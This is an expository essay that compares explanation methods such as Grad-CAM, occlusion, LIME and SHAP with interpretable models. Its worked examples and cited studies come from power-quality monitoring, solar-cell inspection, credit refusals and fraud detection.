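Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The activations of one filter form a grid called a *feature map*, with one value for each region of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps in the last convolutional layer, because these respond to larger structures, such as parts of objects, and still record roughly where those structures are. The method has four steps:

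1. For each feature map, calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in the map, and average these gradients. The average is the map's weight.
2. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
3. Replace negative values with zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and colour it.

The first three steps are, in symbols,

weight(k) = (1/Z) × sum over all positions of ∂(score)/∂A(k, position)

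heatmap = max(0, sum over k of weight(k) × A(k))

where A(k) is feature map k and Z is the number of positions in it. Suppose that a network has two feature maps, each 2 by 2. The first has a 1 at the top left and a weight of 0.5. The second has a 2 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
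| Second map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom right counted against the class almost as strongly as the top left counted for it, but the heatmap shows only the top left. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want the regions that support the class, and negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. They also found that keeping these values made the maps less accurate at locating objects. Dropping them makes sense for a photograph of a dog and a cat, but less so for a solar cell that a network classifies as either cracked or normal, where the missing region may be the best evidence against the flag. To show such regions, they suggest reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. In the example, the second heatmap would show 0.4 at the bottom right and nothing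 elsewhere, which an inspector who receives only the standard map would not see.

Averaging the gradients can also mislead. The first map's weight of 0.5 could come from four gradients of 0.5, or from a gradient of −1 at the top left and 1 at the other three positions. In the second case, a small increase in the top-left activation would lower the score, but Grad-CAM would still show the top left as evidence for the class.

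Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues use, the last feature maps are 14 by 14, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Enlarging the map blends neighbouring values, which makes it look more detailed than the calculation behind it. On a solar cell about 16 centimetres wide, each block is more than a centimetre across, while a crack may be as thin as a hair. Similarly, if a bank used such a network to look for altered cheques, the map could direct an analyst to the amount box but could not pick out the altered stroke of a digit.

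Selvaraju and colleagues add detail to the heatmap by multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the result of a finer gradient method. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (2026) describes other researchers' changes to Grad-CAM itself. Grad-CAM++ calculates the weights differently to better locate small or multiple objects. Score-CAM replaces the gradients with scores from extra runs of the network. LTGrad-CAM adds information from earlier layers, whose maps have a higher resolution.

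To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM's heatmaps with *occlusion*, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions and 0 no relation. This agreement is weak, but three older methods scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220.

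### Voltage waveforms

Researchers can test heatmaps more strictly when they know where the fault is. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated voltage records in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Each record covers ten cycles of mains voltage and contains one of 15 types of disturbance, such as a sag (a temporary drop), a swell (a temporary rise) or an interruption. They had the formula for each disturbance, so they knew exactly which points it affected.

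They trained five small convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Together, the five identified 98.1 percent of the test records correctly. For each of 7,500 records, they averaged the five networks' heatmaps and measured how well the result overlapped the disturbance. If the disturbance covered 100 points, they took the 100 points with the highest relevance and divided the number of points in both sets by the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1, and a score of 0.2 means only a third of the chosen points lay within the disturbance.

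Eight of the 15 types covered nearly the whole record, so almost any heatmap scored close to 1. On the other seven types, the average was 0.196 for Grad-CAM, 0.225 for LIME and 0.300 for occlusion. The averages hide large differences between types, as six of the seven show:

| Disturbance | Grad-CAM | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swell | 0.308 | 0.486 | 0.773 |
| Oscillatory transient (a short burst of ringing) | 0.329 | 0.591 | 0.601 |
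| Sag | 0.273 | 0.318 | 0.364 |
| Interruption | 0.246 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| Impulsive transient (a single sudden jolt) | 0.101 | 0.003 | 0.108 |
| Notch (a very brief cut in the wave) | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.020 |

Chen, Yu and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's weakness on several short events to its coarse resolution. They recommend occlusion as the default for this task, although it also has trouble with the shortest events, because the stretch it blanks out is almost a full cycle long. Occlusion is also slower because it runs the network once for each of about 580 positions, while Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

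The result depends heavily on the measure. Chen, Yu and colleagues also calculated what share of each heatmap's total relevance fell within the disturbance. LIME scored highest at 0.409, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.398 and occlusion at 0.147. A heatmap with a small, intense spot inside a long sag scores well on this measure but badly on overlap. An engineer who wants to know when the sag began and ended needs good overlap, but one who only wants to know where to look first may prefer the intense spot.

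Neither measure tests faithfulness directly, because the disturbance's location is a property of the voltage, not the network. A network might recognize a long swell from a single cycle, and a faithful heatmap would then mark only that cycle and score poorly on overlap. The low scores do show that engineers can't rely on these heatmaps to find the disturbed part of the record, even when the classification is right.

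Grad-CAM in this experiment also differs from the original because Chen, Yu and colleagues took the absolute value of negative relevance instead of setting it to zero. In the 2-by-2 example, the bottom right would then have a value of 0.4 and look like support for the class. They did not test LRP, and they say the ranking applies only to their network, data and settings.

The heatmaps were also sensitive to noise. When Chen, Yu and colleagues added noise with a hundredth of the signal's power, the correlation between the occlusion maps with and without noise fell to 0.112 on the seven harder types. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) tested three versions of one network, with slightly different weights, on a record containing both flicker and a sag. All three classified it correctly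 with similar confidence, but their heatmaps differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had led to the answer. A grid operator who had installed only one of the three would not have seen this difference.

### Solar cells

Engineers can find cracks and breaks in a solar cell by passing a current through it in the dark and photographing the infrared light it gives off. Şahin, Rüstemli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Modern Deep Learning Models for Electroluminescence-Based Solar Cell Defect Detection*, trained four networks on such images, using a set of 20,400 cells, half of them defective. Accuracy on the test images ranged from 98.9 to 99.3 percent. The best network missed about 17 of 1,530 defective cells and wrongly flagged about four normal ones.

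They then drew Grad-CAM and activation maps and examined them by eye. They concluded that all four networks had based their decisions on the damaged regions, and that two, EfficientNet-B2 and MaxViT-T, had focused on the cracks more precisely than the others. However, they did not measure how much the maps overlapped with marked defects, and they trained each network only once. The networks' differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the two with tighter maps were not demonstrably better.

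The network's design may partly explain the tightness. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to images of silicon wafers with nine classes, including several types of defect. For one network, the heatmaps for all nine classes showed nearly the same blob at the upper left. If a defect lay there, the heatmap would look convincing to an inspector. Comparing heatmaps across many cases exposes this fault. Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights and check whether its heatmaps change, can also expose it.

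People who judge a map by eye can also overrate its accuracy. *EBBA-detector* shows an activation map for a solar panel with cracks and "finger interruptions", which are breaks in the thin metal lines that collect the current. Some of the shorter, fainter interruptions appear in blue, the map's colour for low activation, yet the paper presents the map as proof that the model locates these defects effectively. A measure of the overlap between the map and the defects would have counted the blue interruptions as misses.

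Experts' labels can be used to check a heatmap only if they include locations. In *AI-driven fault detection and classification in photovoltaic systems using deep learning techniques*, specialists labelled images of 2,624 cells with the type and severity of the defect, and the researchers used Grad-CAM to verify that their network focused on the damaged areas. Those labels can show whether the network named the right defect, but to score the heatmap, someone would have to mark where the defect is on each cell.

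Once experts have marked defects pixel by pixel in training images, a company can also train a network to outline them, which is called segmentation. *STC-Net* (2026) describes growing interest in segmentation for solar cells because it traces defects more accurately than a network that only classifies the whole image. Marking the training images takes far more work than sorting them into defective and normal, but it lets an inspector compare the network's outline of a suspected crack with the image, and the company can measure how often the outlines are right.

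## The case that attributions are adequate reasons

Many of the people who build, sell and use these systems think a SHAP attribution is a good enough reason for a flag. They argue that a complex model makes fewer mistakes than a readable one, and that mistakes harm both the company and its customers. SHAP uses a published rule to divide the score among the model's inputs, the shares add up to the score, and for tree models a program can calculate them without sampling. Lenders also took reasons from scorecard points long before SHAP existed, so supporters see ranking SHAP values as the same practice applied to a better model.

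Some supervisors cautiously accept attributions as adequate reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which an insurer could use a complex model if it also uses a tool such as Shapley values or LIME and recognises the tool's limits. The association suggests considering a simpler model if the risk is high or the tool is too limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would themselves allow models that are hard to explain but perform better, if firms add safeguards. They are stricter about models that calculate a bank's required capital, which they say regulators might allow only for certain kinds of risk.

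### The gain in accuracy

Uddin and Aziz compared fraud models on 118,108 held-out card payments, of which 4,133 were fraudulent, setting each model's threshold where it performed best. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, caught 35.5 percent of the fraud, and 27.3 percent of its flags were correct. XGBoost caught 39.5 percent, and 60.9 percent of its flags were correct. XGBoost therefore caught about 165 more frauds and wrongly flagged about 1,050 honest payments, compared with about 3,900 for logistic regression. Defenders of complex models can fairly argue that the people spared those roughly 2,850 false flags gained more from the better model than they would have from a more readable reason.

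The accuracy gap between simple and complex models is also large in load forecasting. In tests by Hertel and colleagues, linear regression had a typical error of 554 megawatts, XGBoost 387 and a large neural network 263. Their version with exact SHAP values had an error of 266, so in this case the explanation barely reduced accuracy.

Accuracy and clear attributions don't always go together, though. Uddin and Aziz's graph neural network performed best on their test payments, catching 52.4 percent of the fraud with 70.6 percent of its flags correct. But its SHAP values do not refer directly to the facts of a payment. Logistic regression is also a weak baseline, and Uddin and Aziz leave a comparison with modern interpretable models to future work.

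### From scorecard points to reason codes

Suppose a lender's scorecard awards up to 60 points for payment record, 50 for low card balances and 30 for a long credit history, and the lender requires 100 points. An applicant who gets 25, 10 and 20 has 55 points, so the lender refuses her. She lost 40 points on card balances, 35 on payment record and 10 on length of history, and the lender can give those reasons in that order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that American creditors have long used scorecards and other simple algorithms, and that US rules require the reasons to relate only to factors the system scored.

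SHAP gives the same reasons for this scorecard. If the baseline is an applicant with full marks, switching the card balances to their real value lowers the score by 40 points whichever inputs the program has already switched, so the average drop over all orders is also 40. The two methods differ only when a model contains interactions, because the effect of one input then depends on the others.

The following made-up loan model has one interaction. U is 1 if the applicant has nearly used up her card limits, M is 1 if she missed a payment in the past year, H is 1 if her credit history is shorter than two years, and J is 1 if she has held the same job for five years. Each is 0 otherwise.

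log-odds of default = −3 + 1.2U + 0.9M + 0.3H − 0.4J + 0.6UM

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. All four inputs are 1 for this applicant, so her log-odds are −0.4, which correspond to a 40 percent chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 20 percent.

The lender first chooses which output to explain. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) prefers log-odds to probabilities, because lenders typically fit their models on that scale. The choice affects how large an input's effect looks. In this model, a short credit history adds 0.3 to any applicant's log-odds. That raises the probability from 4.7 to 6.3 percent for an applicant with none of the other features, and from 33 to 40 percent for the refused applicant.

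The lender then chooses a baseline. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares the refused applicant with applicants who passed, which suits the question she is likely to ask. Suppose the lender uses an approved applicant whose four inputs are all 0. His log-odds are −3, so the difference to divide is 2.6. Shapley's rule gives card use and the missed payment each their own effect plus half of the 0.6 that arises only when both are present.

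| Input | Share of the difference | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Card limits nearly used up | +1.5 | Balances too high for credit limits |
| Missed payment in past year | +1.2 | Recent missed payment |
| Credit history under two years | +0.3 | Credit history too short |
| Same job for five years | −0.4 | None |

The lender drops the job because it counted in the applicant's favour, ranks the other inputs by the size of their shares, and looks up the wording for each in a list its staff have prepared. If it used several approved applicants as references, it would calculate the shares against each one and average them before ranking.

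The last step requires some judgment. A real model may have separate inputs for a customer's card balance, her limit and the ratio between them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* treats such inputs as one block and switches them together, so the program never combines one person's balance with another's limit. But the lender cannot tell from a large share for the block whether to write that the balance was too high or the limit too low, and the customer would respond differently to each.

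A lender can't generally get the block's share by adding ordinary TreeSHAP values either. Suppose the 0.6 in the example arises only when a high balance, a low limit and a missed payment occur together. If the program treats these as three separate inputs, each gets 0.2, so the two card inputs get 0.4 together. If it treats the two card inputs as one block, the block gets 0.3.

A correct attribution can also be a poor reason. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) recommends SHAP for justifying individual refusals and gives a low credit score as an example of a key factor. The score may well have driven the model's decision, but it is itself the output of another model, and an applicant told that it was too low learns little about what to change.

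### In a fraud or money-laundering alert

A fraud alert goes to an analyst, so it can show the actual numbers. For the Sunday transfer, the screen might give the score, the baseline average and all four shares, including the −30 for the familiar phone. A refusal letter would leave out that negative share, but the analyst needs it because a familiar phone makes it more likely that the customer sent the money herself. The analyst would then first ask her who the payee is.

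A money-laundering alert could work the same way for an account monitored over a month. Suppose the account scores 72 against an average of 8, and the shares are +31 for the number of cash deposits, +22 for money that leaves within a day, +15 for transfers abroad and −4 for the age of the account. The analyst would know to look at the deposits first, and the bank could store the list with her decision.

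Uddin and Aziz argue that SHAP output can support the records US banks must keep for both kinds of alert. They report that their combined model can score and explain a payment in under six milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for live payments. But their data cover only card and online payments, and they give no example of a laundering alert. They propose beeswarm plots for the audit trail on individual transactions. These charts have one dot per payment for each input and show the pattern across many payments, so a bank would still have to store each flagged payment's own values.

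### Use in companies

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the results of a joint survey with the FCA. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75 percent used AI. Of those, 81 percent used some method to explain their models, 72 percent used feature importance and 64 percent, or roughly 57 firms, used SHAP. More than half used three or more methods. Gradient boosting, the family that includes XGBoost, was the most common type of model, with 32 percent of all reported uses, so TreeSHAP fits the models that firms use most.

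The survey is now two years old. It counts firms rather than decisions, so a firm that shows SHAP values to every fraud analyst counts the same as one whose developers once plotted them for a single model. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 34 percent said they completely understood the technology they had, while 46 percent said they only partly understood it, largely because other companies had built it.

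*Modelexplainability reexplained* (2025), from the vendor Zest AI, claims that both science and law support the company's way of drawing refusal reasons from machine-learning models. It warns that inferior methods can produce inaccurate notices, and it contrasts the company's method with "post hoc" ones that it calls problematic, so it does not defend attributions in general.

FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) reports an outside evaluation of such products, carried out with two Stanford professors. It covered tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, and several open-source tools. A summary of the research, FinRegLab's *Explainability and fairness in machine learning for credit underwriting*, concludes that such tools "hold promise", which falls some way short of calling them adequate, and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent and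 responsible use.

The Spanish utility is a better-documented case because it was already using its detection system to send technicians to customers. In *Non-Technical Losses Detection in Energy Consumption Focusing on Energy Recovery and Explainability*, Coma-Puig and Carmona (2022) describe replacing a model that classified customers with one that predicts an amount of energy. They used Shapley values as well as the usual accuracy scores to check that the new approach was sound.

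Their earlier paper proposes a further check before each campaign. A specialist at the company studies plots of the SHAP values, corrects whatever looks wrong and has the model retrained, repeating this until the patterns make sense. The company draws up its list of visits only after this check. They tried this on records from a region with more than a million customers, including about 10,500 losses and almost 300,000 cases in which the company had found none.

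The first correction was the cut to the 260,000 kWh recovery described earlier. In the second round, they removed the number of times a customer had threatened a technician, because it had almost no effect. In the third, they compared two counts of past losses in the customer's zone. A higher count for the last year raised the prediction. The count for all years raised some high-scoring customers' predictions and lowered others' for no clear reason, so they removed it.

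They then ranked customers held out of training and added up the energy the company had actually recovered from the top 200. The total was 249,243 kWh for the original model and 257,039 kWh for the corrected one, a gain of 3 percent. A broader measure of how well the ranking put large recoveries first, where 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for both models.

This is modest evidence that the corrections improved the model. The gain of about 7,800 kWh is less than a sixth of the second-largest recovery in the data, so it could come from one customer entering the top 200. The test records also came from past visits, which the company had targeted at customers it already suspected. Coma-Puig and Carmona did not compare new campaigns run with and without the corrections.

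The stronger result is that the specialist could see a bad pattern and remove it without measurably reducing accuracy. For supporters of attributions, this also makes the individual reasons more trustworthy, because by the time a technician reads "consumption fell sharply", someone who knows the business has looked at how the model uses that input across thousands of customers. But the specialist is judging plausibility, meaning whether the patterns look right. Coma-Puig and Carmona write that such guidance guarantees the model has learned causes, but concede that a good correlation can be hard to tell from a causal pattern. The count of last year's losses in the zone also stayed in the model, so a household could still move up the list because of its neighbours.

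### Tests on public and historical data

In an April 2026 study, Uddin and Aziz test their explanations more than most fraud researchers do. They cite a review that found over 80 percent of explainable fraud detection studies judge the explanations by how well the model predicts. Uddin and Aziz use public data, so their results show what the methods can do on a benchmark, not what happens in a bank.

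To test stability, they drew 30 samples of 200 payments each, ranked the inputs by average SHAP value in each sample, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are the same. They treat anything above 0.7 as suitable for regulatory records. XGBoost scored 0.991. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, scored 0.496, and a transformer, the type of network that Hertel and colleagues use for demand, scored 0.509. The graph network scored 1.000, but the rankings were of its internal numbers rather than the facts of a payment.

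The XGBoost result supports descriptions of the whole model, because the main inputs hardly change from one batch of payments to the next. But an analyst's file concerns one payment, and the top reason for flagging it could still change if the amount rose slightly or the bank retrained the model. This test would not detect such a change.

The faithfulness results are harder to interpret. Uddin and Aziz kept only the inputs that SHAP ranked highest and measured how well each model could still separate fraud from honest payments. They report this as AUC, the chance that a model scores a random fraudulent payment above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. XGBoost scored 0.5000 with its top five inputs and 0.5108 with its top fifteen. They call XGBoost's explanations faithful, yet they describe the LSTM's nearly identical score of 0.4949 with five inputs as near chance.

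Removing the top inputs instead makes XGBoost's results look better. Its AUC falls by 0.193 without the top five and by 0.288 without the top fifteen, so SHAP had found inputs that the model relies on. Those inputs are not enough on their own, which is a problem for an alert that lists five reasons as though they explained the flag. These figures need some caution because one of the LSTM's scores is −0.0014, and an AUC cannot be negative.

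Uddin and Aziz also used the attributions to combine XGBoost and the LSTM, adjusting each model's weight for every payment according to how far their SHAP values agreed. This raised the AUC from 0.877 with fixed weights to 0.884, but lowered F1, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of correct flags, from 0.509 to 0.488. They blame the LSTM's unreliable attributions. They concede six limits, the most important for reviewers being that no fraud analyst took part, so the study can't show that SHAP improves anyone's decisions. They also accept that an interpretable model may be better for a bank that wants the least regulatory risk, even if it catches less fraud.

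Hertel and colleagues' study was a test on real measurements from 2015 to 2019, not a report of daily use. Grid companies use demand forecasts to spot critical conditions early, so the reasons behind a forecast can become the reasons behind a warning. Most of the SHAP values matched what engineers would expect, with weekends and holidays lowering demand and cold days raising it.

A less obvious pattern appeared in December, when the holiday input raised the forecast on ordinary working days. Hertel and colleagues think the network had learned to treat low December demand as normal and to add demand back for days that were not holidays. An operator who saw "holiday: +" on a working Tuesday might suspect a fault, although the explanation was reasonable once somebody had worked it out.

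### A correct total and doubtful shares

The shares can add up to the score without each being correct. Nanduri and colleagues, whose neural network identified power-system faults with 99 percent accuracy, report nearly perfect "fidelity" for their explanations. For SHAP, their measure compares the model's output with the baseline plus the sum of the shares. If two shares in the alert for the Sunday transfer were swapped, giving −30 to the new payee and +210 to the familiar phone, the total would still be 460 and the fidelity perfect, but the analyst would start with the wrong question.

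Supporters can reply that SHAP does not rest on the total alone. Its other axioms rule out a swap like this one, because they fix every share once the lender has chosen the output and the baseline. This answers the crude form of the objection but leaves the choice of baseline open to challenge. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that an exact total shows that the shares account for the chosen comparison, but not that the lender chose an appropriate one.

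The refused loan shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the lender had also approved someone who had nearly used up her card limits but had none of the other three features. Her log-odds of default were −1.8, a 14 percent chance. She is a closer comparison than the first approved applicant because she only just passed.

| Input | First approved applicant | Second approved applicant | Average of the two |
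|---|---|---|---|
| Card limits nearly used up | +1.5 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Missed payment in past year | +1.2 | +1.5 | +1.35 |
| Credit history under two years | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Same job for five years | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Every column adds up exactly. Card use is the main reason in the first column, disappears in the second and is the second-largest reason in the third.

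A lender could answer that scorecards have the same problem, since the points an applicant loses also depend on whether she is compared with full marks or with a typical approved customer. The lender could set one rule in advance for choosing the baseline and apply it to everyone, so that nobody picks a baseline to suit a case. A letter also usually gives several reasons, and the applicant would see the same three reasons whether the lender used the first column or the average. This is a fair defence of attributions as a consistent procedure, but it does not help an applicant whose lender uses only the second column, because her letter would not mention her cards.

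Hertel and colleagues also generated artificial demand data from a formula, which let them check shares against a known answer. The standard SHAP program, which samples the missing inputs, gave the wrong importance to past demand, the hour and the day of the week, although its shares always add up to the forecast. Their own network came close to the right answer except for the month, whose importance it underestimated. Supporters can argue from this that better calculation solves much of the problem. But Hertel and colleagues obtained the right answer by applying SHAP to the formula itself, so they tested how well a program computes Shapley values, not whether Shapley's rule is the right way to divide a forecast.

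Uddin and Aziz give a more careful reply, advising banks not to present SHAP values as causes and to supplement them with other checks, such as removing a group of inputs to see how much worse the model becomes. In their own example, removing the inputs that link related payments lowered the LSTM's AUC by 0.0294, which they cite as evidence that the inputs SHAP had picked out are causally consistent with fraud. This evidence is weaker for XGBoost, whose explanations they recommend for official records, because the same removal lowered its AUC by only 0.0017.

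## The case for interpretable models instead

All of these defences assume that the company needs a complex model. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that anyone making high-stakes decisions should use a model that people can read, which needs no separate explanation.

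### Rudin's argument

If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, the company could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore disagree with it in some cases. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time. It is wrong the other 10 percent of the time, and because people can't tell when, they can't rely on it in any case.

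A simple model can match another model's outputs and still explain it wrongly, because it may rely on inputs that the other model never uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on inputs such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

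This argument applies most directly to LIME, which fits a simple model to imitate the complex one. SHAP only divides a single score into shares. An analyst who treated the shares for the made-up fraud score as a rule would expect a payment of a usual amount to a new payee to score 10 + 50 = 60 and be flagged, but it scores 40. SHAP's defenders can fairly say that she misused the shares, which are correct averages for the one payment they describe. But Rudin also objects that an explanation can be accurate and still omit too much to show what the model is doing. She would call these shares summaries or trends, not explanations.

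The case for switching to interpretable models also depends on their accuracy. Rudin claims that complex models often do no better than simple ones on well-prepared tables of meaningful inputs. Her theoretical reason is that many different models usually fit a limited set of past cases about equally well. She calls this group the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model, though she concedes that finding it may take more computing and expertise than fitting a complex one.

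Rudin thinks users should choose an interpretable model when it predicts as well as a complex one, and she suggests that the law could require this for certain high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes a little further, saying it is unclear whether such decisions ever need a complex model.

### Reading the contributions directly

A scorecard is the simplest case, since its points are the contributions. Developers usually get the points from a logistic regression, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes as still the default in regulated retail lending. Rounding the regression's weights to whole points tends to lose accuracy, according to Rudin. She describes an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that searches whole-number points directly for the set that minimises

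average error on past cases + λ × number of inputs with non-zero points

where a larger λ gives a shorter scorecard and a worse fit.

A *generalised additive model* replaces each input's fixed points with a curve or table, so that the effect can rise, level off or reverse:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log-odds. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), a type of additive model developed at Microsoft Research, builds these tables from shallow decision trees. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) describes how the program cycles through the inputs one at a time, making a small correction at each step. Each of these trees uses a single input, so the program can add all the trees for that input into one table. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular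 Regression* (2026) describes the table's contribution as constant within each range of values. Most EBMs also include tables for a few pairs of inputs.

Here is a made-up additive score for electricity meters, with a starting value of 5:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Fall in consumption | under 20%: 0; 20–50%: 15; over 50%: 40 |
| Consumption compared with similar customers | over 80%: 0; 40–80%: 10; under 40%: 25 |
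| Past losses in the building | none: 0; any: 12 |

The flat described earlier went from 290 kWh a month to 90, a fall of 69 percent, which left it at about 31 percent of what similar customers use. If its building has no past losses, it scores 5 + 40 + 25 + 0 = 70. A reader can see what each input contributed from the sum, without removing inputs, drawing samples or averaging over orders.

But someone still has to choose the zero point of each table. A developer could subtract 10 from every entry in the first table and add 10 to the starting value without changing any customer's score. Developers commonly make each table average zero over the training data. The company might instead use the customers it has visited, most of whom had large falls in consumption. Suppose the three tables average 5, 6 and 3 points over all customers and 30, 8 and 6 over visited ones.

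| | As written | Zero is the average customer | Zero is the average visited customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in consumption | 40 | 35 | 10 |
| Low compared with similar customers | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| No past losses in the building | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Starting value | 5 | 19 | 49 |
| Score | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The top reason changes in the last column. SHAP with independent removal would give the same contributions as the last two columns if it used those customers as its reference data, so using an interpretable model does not determine which baseline is right. It does fix the difference in contributions between any two customers. A fall of 69 percent always counts for 25 points more than a fall of 30 percent, regardless of the baseline or the other inputs.

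In an additive model with pair terms, the developer must also choose how to divide effects between the single-input tables and the pair tables. The fraud score 10 + 30A + 20B + 40AB is already such a model. An analyst can read the 40 points for the combination directly, whereas SHAP splits them between the two inputs. However, the developer could get identical scores by putting everything except the constant 10 into the pair table, with entries of 0, 30, 20 and 90, and leaving the single tables at zero. Researchers have proposed rules for "purifying" pair tables by moving as much as possible into the single tables, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) cites one.

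Readable contributions help most when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Suppose the utility learns that the flat has stood empty since the spring. The reviewer can see that 65 of its 70 points come from low consumption, which the vacancy explains, so there is almost no reason left to visit. Rudin argues that people find it very hard to work out how much such outside information should change a complex model's score.

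### How much accuracy a readable model costs

How much accuracy a company loses by using an interpretable model depends heavily on which one it tries. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of models beat simpler ones by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC on credit data. *TabArena* (2025), a general benchmark for tabular data, rates models the way chess players are rated. Its best linear model is rated 919 and its best XGBoost model 1446. On the usual chess scale, XGBoost would do better on about 19 data sets out of 20, though the ratings do not show by how much.

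Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) seem to come much closer to the accuracy of boosted trees. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested an EBM and a more compact readable model against carefully tuned boosted trees on 40 data sets. The compact model's average AUC was within 0.014 of the boosted trees', and the EBM's was slightly higher than the compact model's. Sixteen of the data sets were artificial and designed to test interactions, so these averages don't predict performance on a loan book, but they suggest that a model can be readable without sacrificing much accuracy.

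The pair tables seem to matter. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a model whose tables can change from one region of the data to another. This model outperformed a plain additive model on 11 of 24 real data sets and never did worse. An EBM with pair tables outperformed the new model on 11 of the 24 and did worse on one.

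For credit, the largest recent test is by Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, who compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. The winner was TabPFN-3, a large neural network that its developers had already trained on a great many artificial tables. A lender gives it past loans with their outcomes together with the new applications, and it predicts defaults without any further training. Its average AUC was 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees. In a further test on six of the data sets, the researchers removed defaults to make them rarer:

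| Default rate | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Logistic regression performs much worse than CatBoost when defaults are common and slightly better when they are very rare. None of the 33 methods in the benchmark is an additive model with tables or curves, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap an explainable boosting machine (EBM) would close.

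Pre-trained networks also weaken the Rashomon argument. With only 750 loans, logistic regression scored 0.673 and CatBoost 0.677, as Rudin would expect, since so few loans are not enough to distinguish between the models. TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, probably because it uses patterns from its pre-training that nobody could find in the 750 loans. A readable model fitted to those loans alone may be unable to match it.

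However, TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. Baesens and colleagues note that lenders can recalibrate the predictions, and that the bias matters less for ranking applicants. Refusals are also harder to explain, because each prediction depends on the past loans the lender supplied as well as on the network. Baesens and colleagues want researchers to test whether attributions stay the same when those loans change.

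A lead of 0.014 in AUC may also be worth very little. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined five models and raised AUC by 0.0143 over the best single model. At their chosen threshold, the combined model caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a random forest did, and it cut the cost of errors by less than 2 percent. A lender should therefore compare the models' decisions at its own threshold before giving up an interpretable model.

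In fraud detection, AUC can hide a large gap between models. In the card-payment test by Uddin and Aziz, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.815 and XGBoost 0.870. On a measure that averages the share of flags that are correct as the threshold falls, they scored 0.168 and 0.469, and the graph network scored 0.633. Random flags would score about 0.035. Uddin and Aziz are unsure whether the graph network found real patterns in the links between payments or just benefited from pooling data from related payments. If pooling explains its score, a bank could add pooled figures, such as the average amount on the same card, to a readable model.

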